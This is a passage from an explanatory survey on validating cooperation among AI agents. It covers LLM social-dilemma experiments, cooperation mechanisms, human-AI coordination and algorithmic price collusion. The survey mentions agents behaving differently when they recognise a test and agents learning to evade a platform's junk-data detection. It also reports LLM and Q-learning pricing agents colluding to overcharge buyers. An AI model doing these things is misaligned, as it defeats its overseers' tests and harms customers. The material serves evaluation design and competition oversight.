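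*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler prediction. An agent that cares only about payoffs should play as before if every payoff is made ten times larger, because its best replies stay the same. Five models each played 2,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against themselves, with payoffs multiplied by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and prompts in five languages. The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten factors.

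| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five ranges are larger than chance would produce. The average over the five models varied by only 15 percentage points, because the models often moved in opposite directions. An operator who tested Grok with payoffs in thousandths of a dollar and then deployed it with payoffs in dollars could find that it behaves very differently, although the game is the same.

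Some evolutionary models predict that unconditional defection spreads as payoffs are scaled up. In these models, agents in a finite population copy those with higher payoffs, and larger payoff differences make the copying more reliable. In Han and colleagues' pooled data, however, play resembling unconditional defection became less common as payoffs grew. This doesn't refute the evolutionary models, because they describe how a population changes, and the language models stayed the same throughout.

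### Other explanations and how to control for them

A language model may respond to the wording of a game as well as to its payoffs. In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to criticise and rewrite its strategies raised the share of runs won by an aggressive majority from 12% to 59%. This increase was larger than the difference between any two of the four newer models with the simplest prompt. In Huynh and colleagues' study, rephrasing the rules alone lowered Grok's average contribution from 35.1 to 20.6 units.

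A single adjective in a prompt can have the opposite of its intended effect. In Han and colleagues' study, Qwen cooperated far more when the prompt described it as selfish than when it described it as cooperative. One possible reason is that the prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect is one who helps the police. The study also compares languages, but its Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties while telling the agent to maximise a reward, so differences between languages may come from that contradiction.

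Neutral action labels keep a model from choosing an action for its name, although the rest of the wording can still influence it. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with pairs of letters such as J and F, and randomised both the pair and the order of the options. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story, but didn't do so on a large scale. In their study of large groups, Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude so that the results wouldn't depend on one word. A designer should also test the exact prompt that the deployed agent will receive, since the average result over many wordings may not match the result for any one of them.

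Even with neutral labels, a model can recognise a famous game from its training data and repeat the standard advice about it. In the 2025 study, Willis and colleagues disguised the game as situations such as a trade negotiation, but the models still wrote strategies typical of game theory. The researchers take this as a sign that agents will reason the same way about real situations. That may be true of situations with an equally clear structure, but real platforms rarely have such clearly defined payoffs.

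A better control changes the game so that the familiar answer is wrong. Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk games do this, because an equal split is wasteful when there is no risk. In the data-swapping game, a tester could lower the continuation probability to 0.2, where no cooperative equilibrium exists. An agent that still opens with clean data is not following the payoffs.

A study can record many decisions but few independent observations. Affonso's study contains 826,990 decisions, but only 56 to 616 cooperation trials per model. Choices within a game depend on each other, as they did in the Aragón experiment, so Han and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues calculate their uncertainty from whole games. Ten games per condition are still few. If a group succeeds in all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at that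 level takes 59 games without a failure.

Repeating a simulation with the same strategies doesn't show how much the results depend on which strategies the model happened to write. Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs establish, to within a few percentage points, how often 25 particular aggressive strategies win, but another 25 from the same model might do better or worse. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the conclusions apply only to the strategies collected. A study can control for this by having the model write several separate sets of strategies and comparing the results.

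An agent that notices it is being tested may behave differently than it does on the platform. Games with numbered rounds and explicit payoffs look like tests, and Huynh and colleagues' stated-goal prompt describes a paid experiment. The fall in contributions at zero risk could partly reflect that description, though the researchers attribute it to the goal. They could check by stating the same goal without mentioning an experiment. A designer can also place test exchanges among an agent's ordinary tasks, in the same format, and compare its choices with those in the platform's logs.

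Having a model write its strategy in advance, as Willis and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem. The finished program responds to the history of moves and has no information about who is watching, and a designer can check it for rules that apply only under test conditions. The model may still have recognised a test when it wrote the program, but the designer tests the same program that later runs.

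### When the model behind the agent is replaced

Developers regularly replace their language models, and the new version may behave differently. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8% over three generations of Google's Flash models. Upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would therefore roughly double an agent's defection rate, from 49.7% to 93.7%, which would invalidate a forecast based on the old agent. Affonso warns that the same upgrade would make a company's agent defect 33 times as often, but the figures don't support that number.

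A new version can also match the old one in one test and differ in another, so a single comparison can miss important differences. From an equal start without errors, aggressive agents won 4% of runs with strategies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. From an aggressive majority, the share of runs they won was lower with the newer model when there were no errors (12%, down from 36%), but higher when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed (60%, up from 41%). Some of these differences may come from the particular strategies collected or the change of coding model.

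A validation applies to a particular version of a language model, with its prompt and settings, and it is better for the validation to expire when the provider replaces that version than after a fixed number of months. Keeping the same version helps for as long as the provider offers it. If the agent runs a program that a language model wrote earlier, replacing the language model does not change the agent's behavior until someone asks for a new program.

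To apply an earlier validation to a new version of the agent, the designer needs evidence about the behaviour on which the recommendation depends. If the recommendation is to reciprocate, this includes how often the agent cooperates after cooperation and after defection, what it does near the end of a contract, and whether it responds when the payoffs change. A similar average isn't enough, for the reasons given earlier. The designer should test both versions with the same co-players and prompts, and decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable.

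Stable results across past versions are weaker evidence, but they can justify a shorter retest. Affonso's four frontier Claude models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. The developer's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, so the frontier results are little help in predicting the effect of switching to a cheaper model.

The designer also has to retest when other companies change their agents, which they may do without telling anyone. In Huynh and colleagues' games, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributes nothing in the last round, replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

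## Testing the recommended design itself

A designer can check a model's recommendation by building the recommended design and comparing it with alternatives. This is a more direct check than retesting an agent after every update, which shows whether the agent still behaves as the model assumes. The trial tests the model's assumptions about payoffs, behaviour and equilibrium together, including any that nobody has thought to examine. Success doesn't prove that the model is right, because a design can work for reasons the model leaves out.

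### What to compare

Suppose the recommended design for the data-swapping platform is a contract under which an agent that sends junk in exchange for clean data gives its co-player 3 points. The trial needs to compare this contract with a baseline that has no contracts, and also with a rival design, such as longer relationships or a public record of past exchanges. The rival is needed because many rules would probably improve on having none, and the designer has to choose between them.

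Some co-players should be agents that the designer didn't use during development, preferably from other companies. They serve the same purpose as held-out data.

The designer should measure both each agent's payoff and the pair's total, because the two can move in opposite directions. If an agent switches from junk to clean data while its partner keeps sending junk, the total rises from 2 to 5, but the agent's own payoff falls from 1 to 0, so its owner would soon switch it back. An agent that starts exploiting a cooperative partner raises its own payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the total from 6 to 5.

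The test should assign versions at random, since the companies that volunteer for contracts may be the ones that already send clean data. Assigning whole groups is also better than assigning single agents, because agents in the same group react to one another.

### Four mechanisms and six language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms on the same language-model agents in four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveller's Dilemma and a trust game. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both players receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns.

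The last column below applies the grim-trigger formula from the data-swapping game to each dilemma.

| Dilemma | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate | Payoff for defecting alone | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 20 (second player) | 0.625 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

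Tewolde and colleagues added four kinds of mechanism to these games:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. On the data-swapping platform, a mediator could send clean data for both agents if both delegate, and junk for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than sending junk, and it earns 3 instead of 1 if the co-player delegates too.
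- Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. With the 3-point payment described above, sending clean data earns 3 whatever the co-player does, while sending junk earns 2 or 1.

The researchers prove that each mechanism can sustain cooperation. If an outcome gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game does, mediation and contracts each have an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation do too if the continuation probability is high enough. The proof extends grim trigger to all four mechanisms, with that Nash equilibrium of the original game as the punishment. The experiments use a continuation probability of 0.8, which is above all four thresholds in the table.

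The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played every possible combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, each agent wrote a proposal, the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

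Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after the researchers let the mix of models evolve under a version of the replicator equation. They couldn't do this for reputation.

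| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts clearly do better than no mechanism. The order of the top three is less certain, because the reported margins of error are 14 percentage points for repetition, 8 for mediation and 4 for contracts.

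Selection makes the mechanisms look almost perfect because it removes the agents that use them badly. Selection would help a platform whose customers readily switch to models that earn higher payoffs. An operator who has to accept whatever agents arrive should rely on the middle column.

The averages also don't show how the gains were divided. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 56% and GPT-4o 45%. Payments between players had moved much of the gain to one side. A company using Claude might reasonably object to such a mechanism, even if it looks excellent on the joint measure.

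### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

These results are consistent with the theorem, because universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. But the theorem alone gives a designer no reason to prefer contracts to reputation, and the choice made a large difference.

The results for reputation differed most from theory. The fuller record should help because it shows whether a player defected against a cheat or an honest partner, but agents did slightly worse with it, although the difference is within the margin of error. Agents also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. When the researchers varied the settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better at lower continuation probabilities, even though agents then have less reason to protect their records.

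Repetition worked about equally well at continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. All three values are above the threshold of 0.5, so cooperation was possible throughout, and the similar results do not show another failure to respond to incentives. A test at 0.3 would be more informative. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen departed more clearly from the incentives by often defecting in the first round of the repeated Traveller's Dilemma and public goods game, before any other player had defected.

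The results for mediation and contracts depend partly on how well the agents write proposals. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, every model except Claude made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. One good proposal was often enough, since the agents could vote for it. An operator who writes the contract avoids this source of failure but uses a different design from the one Tewolde and colleagues tested.

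A mechanism can also make an easy problem harder. The tests included a stag hunt, a game in which players gain nothing by defecting on a cooperator and only need to trust each other. Every mechanism except contracts solved it for GPT-4o and Qwen. Contracts may have been too complicated for these models.

### Telling agents how similar they are

Another proposed mechanism is to tell agents how similar they are to each other. Nash equilibrium assumes that only one agent changes its choice at a time, but two agents that run the same model may well change their choices together. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) base an equilibrium concept on this possibility, where b is the probability that when one agent switches, its co-player makes the same switch.

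With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in the table above, an agent that considers abandoning mutual cooperation expects 1 if its co-player switches too and 3 if it doesn't, an average of

b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b.

If b is above 1/2, this is less than the 2 points from cooperating. An agent that considers abandoning mutual defection then expects 2b points, which is more than 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 1/2.

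The reasoning is controversial. Evidential decision theory lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, but causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends defection however similar the agents are. Kundu and colleagues ask whether language models behave as the concept predicts, without trying to settle that dispute.

Nine models received a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round, and each decision was sampled ten times. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. This roughly matches the theory, though the models were somewhat more cautious than it predicts. The other three didn't fit the theory. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, GPT-4o's choices were largely random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score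 of 80% but never at higher scores.

The models were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. In some trials, the researchers told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how a co-player will act. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Claude and Gemini responded to the random scores too. The theory justifies cooperation only if b describes the co-player's decision, so it gave these agents no reason to respond to the random scores.

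Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores from the models' answers to published tests. Scores based on moral choices recovered about 73% of the possible gain from cooperation, while those based on very hard academic questions recovered less than 2%, because the models' answers differed widely. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on those academic questions, they recovered 62%. A designer who tests "similarity signals" without fixing how to calculate them could therefore report that they recover almost none of the gain or most of it.

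The joint payoff can again hide a problem. Suppose four of the five models always cooperate, GPT always defects, and each plays every model, including a copy of itself. The average payoff is 1.8, or 80% of the possible gain, the same as for contracts. But GPT earns 2.6 while the others earn 1.6, so defection would spread if companies copied the best earner.

### Better fit and better agents

A formal model can also guide the design of a single agent, by predicting what the people or agents around it will do. In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) used a negotiation game to test whether the model with the best fit produces the best agent. Two proposers each offer to trade coloured chips with a responder, who can accept one offer or neither. Players use the chips to move towards a goal on a board. Each proposer sees the responder's chips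 but not the other proposer's.

Ficici and Pfeffer first had 69 people play, and fitted three models of how a proposer chooses an offer. In the simplest model, the proposer considers only their own options. In the next, the proposer also considers the responder's likely reaction, and in the most complex, the rival's likely offer as well. They built two agents on each model. The imitating agent makes the offer that a person would most probably make, according to the model. The best-reply agent uses the model to predict the rival's offer, then makes the offer that should earn it the most.

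Another 59 people then played with these agents in 45 starting positions. The second column gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the offers people made, calculated from the reported fit on held-out data. Random guessing would score 2.4%.

| What the modelled proposer considers | Probability given to real offers | Points gained by imitating agent | Points gained by best-reply agent |
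|---|---|---|---|
| Own options | 5.0% | 574 | 1,427 |
| Also the responder | 5.8% | 1,325 | 1,575 |
| Also the rival proposer | 6.4% | 1,739 | 1,531 |

People in the same role gained 1,693. Among the imitating agents, those with a better fit got better results, and a seemingly tiny improvement in fit tripled the gain. The simplest model's preferred offers asked for about 44 points more than people's offers did, and responders rejected most of them.

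Model fit made little difference among the best-reply agents, and the best-fitting model came second. An agent that used this model to imitate people did best of all, but one that used it to try to outsmart them did worse than humans. The gap in joint payoff was even larger. Responders gained 1,870 points from the best imitator and only 498 from the best-reply agent built on the same model.

Ficici and Pfeffer blame a separate model of the responder, which led the best-reply agents to expect people to accept greedy offers. An agent that searches for the highest predicted payoff is especially vulnerable to such errors, because it tends to choose offers whose chance of acceptance the model overestimates. A good average fit gives little protection if the agent chooses offers for which the fit is poor.

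The experiment probably exaggerates the differences between agents, since the researchers chose starting positions in which the agents would make different offers. Imitation also isn't always best, because an agent that copies people is unlikely to do much better than they do, which is a drawback wherever people cooperate badly.

### Partners the agent hasn't trained with

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how much a rough model of people helps an agent that shares all its rewards with a human partner. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup. Some agents had trained only with copies of themselves or with other agents, while another had trained with a model that imitated recorded human play.

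The researchers split the recordings for each kitchen into two halves. They fitted one human model to the first half for training, and another to the second half to serve as a held-out partner. The agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the held-out partner. In one kitchen, for example, they used only one of the two pots and waited for soup while their partner filled the other. The agent trained with the human model did much better with that partner.

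With 60 real people, that agent beat the others in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated partner couldn't do.

Carroll and colleagues also found that the same human model could do harm. An agent that planned ahead did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it planned with the model built from the first half of the recordings but was paired with the partner built from the second half, it got stuck in loops. As in the negotiation game, whether an imperfect model helped depended on how the agent used it.

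They considered another explanation for the learning agent's success: the human model merely exposed it to more varied situations. Later work gives this some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four *Overcooked* agents with 25 people. Only CoMeDi, designed to handle many different conventions, scored significantly above the average for pairs with an expert human partner. But the variety in training has to include differences in what partners want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person might want to cook only tomato soup. An agent trained with a range of artificial partners ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

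When interests conflict, success with other programs is an even weaker guide to success with people. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms on six measures, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only S++, which switches between simpler strategies according to how well they perform, ranked near the top on every measure at every length. It cooperates with similar partners, exploits weak ones and limits its losses, much as Powers and Shoham's criteria require. Yet when S++ played with people, both players cooperated in less than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people did no better.

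Crandall and colleagues then enabled the algorithm to send and understand simple messages about its plans, and named the result S#. In a final study with 66 volunteers, allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. The comparisons of 25 algorithms could not have revealed this because they did not include messages. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study of a robot that used S#, argues that machines should both advocate efficient but risky solutions and help people consider them. The study covers one robot and one scenario, and cautions that other algorithms could lead to different forms of cooperation.

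### What a successful trial leaves open

Even held-out co-players rarely try to defeat the design. The selection test in *CoopEval* changes how common existing models are but doesn't produce new ones, and Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future research. A designer can go further by training an agent solely to earn as much as possible under the new rules.

In the data-swapping example, such an agent might learn to produce junk that passes the platform's checks. If the platform detects junk with probability q, an agent that sends it to a cooperative partner expects a payoff of 5 − 3q. Sending clean data earns 3, so the contract works only if q is above 2/3. A trial with ordinary agents might put q at 90%, but an agent that learns to evade detection could lower it below 2/3. Similarity signals have a comparable weakness, since an agent could learn to answer the moral questions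 as others do and then defect.

Designs that work for two or three agents may also fail in larger populations. If a contract takes effect only when every agent accepts it, and each accepts independently with probability 98%, three agents will all accept 94% of the time, but 100 agents will all accept only 13% of the time. Similarity signals had little effect with more than two players, although the theoretical threshold in the three-player public goods game is still 1/2. Kundu and colleagues' general guarantee also weakens as the number of players grows. At 95% similarity, it limits each player's loss relative to the best common strategy to 5% of the payoff range for two players, but to 92% for 50 players.

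Finally, the agents may disagree about what cooperation is. Suppose two companies' agents can swap data only if they use the same format. Format A gives the first company 4 points and the second 1, format B gives them 2 each, and they get nothing if they use different formats. An agent trained to maximise the total will choose A, and an agent trained to protect the worse-off side will choose B. If the companies train their agents in these different ways, both earn nothing, even though both agents are trying to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021).

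Researchers trained agents in two kinds of games. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents usually cooperated even with partners that had trained separately. In games like the choice of formats, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents pursued the same idea of a good outcome, and sharply when they pursued different ones. Testing agents only with partners from their own training would not have revealed these drops.

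Stastny and colleagues found that agents did better if they had several acceptable standards and switched when they noticed that their partner was following another one. In the repeated format game, they failed only if the two agents had no acceptable standard in common. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up accepting the stubborn agent's standard. Each company therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, and two stubborn agents may never agree.

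The operator faces the same disagreement when choosing how to score the trial. Format A ranks first by total payoff, but format B ranks first by the payoff of the worse-off company. The operator should choose between these two measures before seeing the results.

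## Field evidence from pricing algorithms

A trial covers only the co-players, stakes and duration that the designer chose. Field data come from agents that companies have deployed. Such data are scarce for most kinds of AI agent, but pricing software is an exception. Economists have simulated algorithms that learn to set prices against each other, and have also studied a real market in which sellers adopted pricing software.

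### Why high prices count as cooperation

Two sellers competing for the same customers play a version of the data-swapping game. The table shows each seller's profit per 100 potential customers in a simulated market. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduced this market to two prices. Each unit costs the seller 1.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
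| Seller charges 1.93 | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one. Keeping prices high is therefore the cooperative move, as in the earlier example of two pricing agents. The payoffs leave out the buyers, who pay 31% more at the high price, and the share of potential customers who buy falls from 94% to 73%. A competition authority or platform operator wants to prevent this cooperation, and knowing what sustains it helps them do so.

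Repeated play could sustain cooperation. Under a grim-trigger strategy, the minimum discount factor is (36.8 − 33.8)/(36.8 − 22.3), or about 0.21. It rises to about 0.4 if a seller can choose the most profitable undercut instead of dropping its price to 1.47.

### Algorithms that learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning algorithms loose in this market with 15 possible prices, from slightly below the competitive price of 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of 1.93. Each algorithm remembers only the last pair of prices, so it can face 15² = 225 situations. Its table of estimated values therefore has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and after every period it updates the one it has just used:

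new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ, here 0.95, plays the same role as the continuation probability. The algorithm tries a random price with probability e^(−βt) in period t and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. With the main setting for β, the probability of a random choice is still 67% after 100,000 periods but only 2% after a million.

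The researchers measured success by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers act as a single monopolist. They tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 sessions each. The average gain lay between 70% and 90%, and was 85% in the main setting. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

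Economists usually call high prices collusive only if sellers sustain them by punishing price cuts. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues let the algorithms settle, forced one to undercut its rival for a single period, and then let both follow their learned rules. The rival typically responded by cutting its price from the shared 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices climbed back within five to seven periods. Undercutting lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, usually by 3% to 4%.

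The experiments also included cases where punishment couldn't work. Lowering δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, cut the profit gain to 16%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively. Both results fit the theory of repeated games well.

### Training time and the choice of settings

Learning took about 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would last 97 years.

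Den Boer and colleagues add that the sellers would never notice the gain. With δ = 0.95, profit after period 165 makes up less than 0.1% of the discounted total, and until then the algorithms choose nearly all their prices at random. This objection depends on an unrealistic discount factor, since a firm that discounts by 5% an hour values tomorrow's profit at 29% of today's. A realistic hourly δ would be very close to 1, but den Boer and colleagues find that the profit gain shrinks as δ approaches 1 and that, in the two-price game, the share of sessions ending in a collusive equilibrium falls to zero.

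Calvano and colleagues had already suggested in their 2020 paper that firms would presumably train their algorithms in a simulated market first. To test how much of the learning would carry over, they paired algorithms from different training sessions. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. At one price change an hour, this retraining would still take years. Faster learning methods are a better answer to the problem of slow learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes algorithms that learned collusive pricing much sooner than Q-learning did, though only in some runs.

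The range of permitted prices also inflates the algorithms' profits. Most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive one, so two sellers who choose at random earn 28.0 per 100 customers, a profit gain of 50%. If the range were symmetric around the competitive price, random pricing would earn less than competition. The range explains high profits early in a session, but not at the end, because short-sighted and memoryless algorithms used the same range and learned to price low. When Calvano and colleagues extended the range downwards to just below cost, the gain stayed above 60%.

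Another objection is that both sellers in the main experiments use the same algorithm and settings and start at the same time. The version of *Artificial Collusion* accepted by *Management Science* argues that this much synchronisation would itself suggest a cartel agreement. It also reports that the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that they needed to study more varied competitors.

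### Did the algorithms learn to punish?

Prices can stay high simply because neither algorithm has discovered that undercutting pays. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls this spurious collusion and shows that it arises if an algorithm starts with very optimistic estimates and explores only by correcting them. Such an algorithm charges high prices even without a memory. Memoryless algorithms that explored randomly learned to charge the lowest price above cost. The paper concludes that the high prices in its own experiments were genuinely collusive, citing the algorithms' response to the forced price cut.

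Den Boer and colleagues construct two rules, one for each seller, that produce the same response without being an equilibrium. Both sellers start at the high price, and each later charges the low price only if seller A alone charged it last time.

1. The experimenter forces A to cut its price.
2. Both sellers charge the low price in the next period, as if B were punishing A.
3. Both return to the high price, and A has lost money overall.

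Yet B could undercut A in every period and A would never respond. Forcing only A to cut its price would not reveal this.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) tested 1,024 trained pairs of pricing algorithms with learning switched off, so that each algorithm kept its final rule. The tests first confirmed the original finding. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut too in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 946. But when one seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also responded with a lower price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible starting situation led back to the same prices, so the return to high prices after a cut was not evidence of a rule aimed at punishing price cuts.

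Punishing a price increase is odd but doesn't rule out collusion because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, grim trigger does it too. A more damaging result is that the best possible plan against a rival's fixed rule would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained. The algorithms had learned responses that deter a single price cut but not a longer, well-planned departure.

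This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both algorithms were playing best responses in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check considered only one departure followed by a return to the old rule. They also trained their algorithms slightly differently. With the original stopping rule, which they tested on only five pairs, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

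They then matched sellers from different pairs, still without learning. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The high prices therefore depended on each seller facing the rival it had learned with. An authority that tested one such algorithm against unfamiliar opponents would probably find nothing wrong, even though the same algorithm overcharges customers when it faces its usual rival. Replacing or retraining one of the sellers would lower prices, at least until the new pair learned to raise them again.

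Some pricing algorithms learn a recognisable punishment rule. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning algorithm, trained against itself, that rewards mutual cooperation and punishes a deviation for exactly one period. Its competitors earn more by colluding with it than by undercutting it. Validators therefore have to check, for each algorithm, whether punishment sustains the prices it learns.

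### Language models as sellers

The experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model agents can collude at buyers' expense without being told to and without communicating directly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives as a motive for these experiments that language models can set prices without first needing hundreds of thousands of rounds in a particular market. Earlier pricing algorithms took a long time to train and competitors might have exploited them, whereas a language model comes already trained and takes instructions in ordinary language.

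*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) extends this to a market with several products, in which sellers choose how much of each to supply instead of setting prices. The agents divided the market between them. An authority that looked only for two sellers charging the same high price for the same product could miss this arrangement.

Most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. Real sellers may use different models, prompts and information. Language models differ widely in how much they cooperate, as described earlier, so a result from two copies of one model may not hold in a mixed market. These differences don't show whether prices would be higher or lower in a mixed market, since one patient seller might lead others to raise theirs.

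### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks, dates on which a marker of algorithmic pricing changed abruptly at a station and stayed changed. How often a station changes its price would be one such marker. Most breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, although some stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons.

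Comparing adopters with non-adopters could still mislead, because stations choose whether to adopt. For example, a station might buy the software after a competitor closes, and then earn more because the competitor has gone. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, a variable that changes the station's chance of adopting but should have no other effect on its margin.

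Suppose a headquarters decision raises the share of its stations using the software by 40 percentage points, and margins across all its stations rise by 4% on average. If the decision affected margins only through adoption, the software must have raised them by 4%/0.4 = 10% at the stations that adopted because of it. The estimate would be too high if headquarters had introduced a new pricing policy at the same time that also raised margins.

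Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. Assad and colleagues report that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. According to the Marketing Science Institute's announcement of a talk by Daniel Ershov, one of the researchers, margins rose by 30% in markets with two or three stations if all of them adopted (MSI, 2024). At a station earning 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 30% increase would raise the margin to 13 cents and, if costs stayed the same, the pump price by 2%.

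The comparison between markets is the most informative part of the study. Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, as they should have if it simply predicted demand better. Pairs with only one adopter did not gain either, so the benefit does not seem to come from each adopter on its own. The results suggest that the effect arises when algorithms respond to each other's prices, as it does in the simulations.

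They are only indirect evidence for learned punishment, because other mechanisms could produce the same pattern:

- Both algorithms may have failed to discover that undercutting pays, as in spurious collusion.
- The owners may have told the software to match the rival's price. A station gains little from cutting its price if the other follows at once, even if neither algorithm learns anything.
- Competing stations may have bought from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss how a shared supplier can coordinate the prices of its customers.

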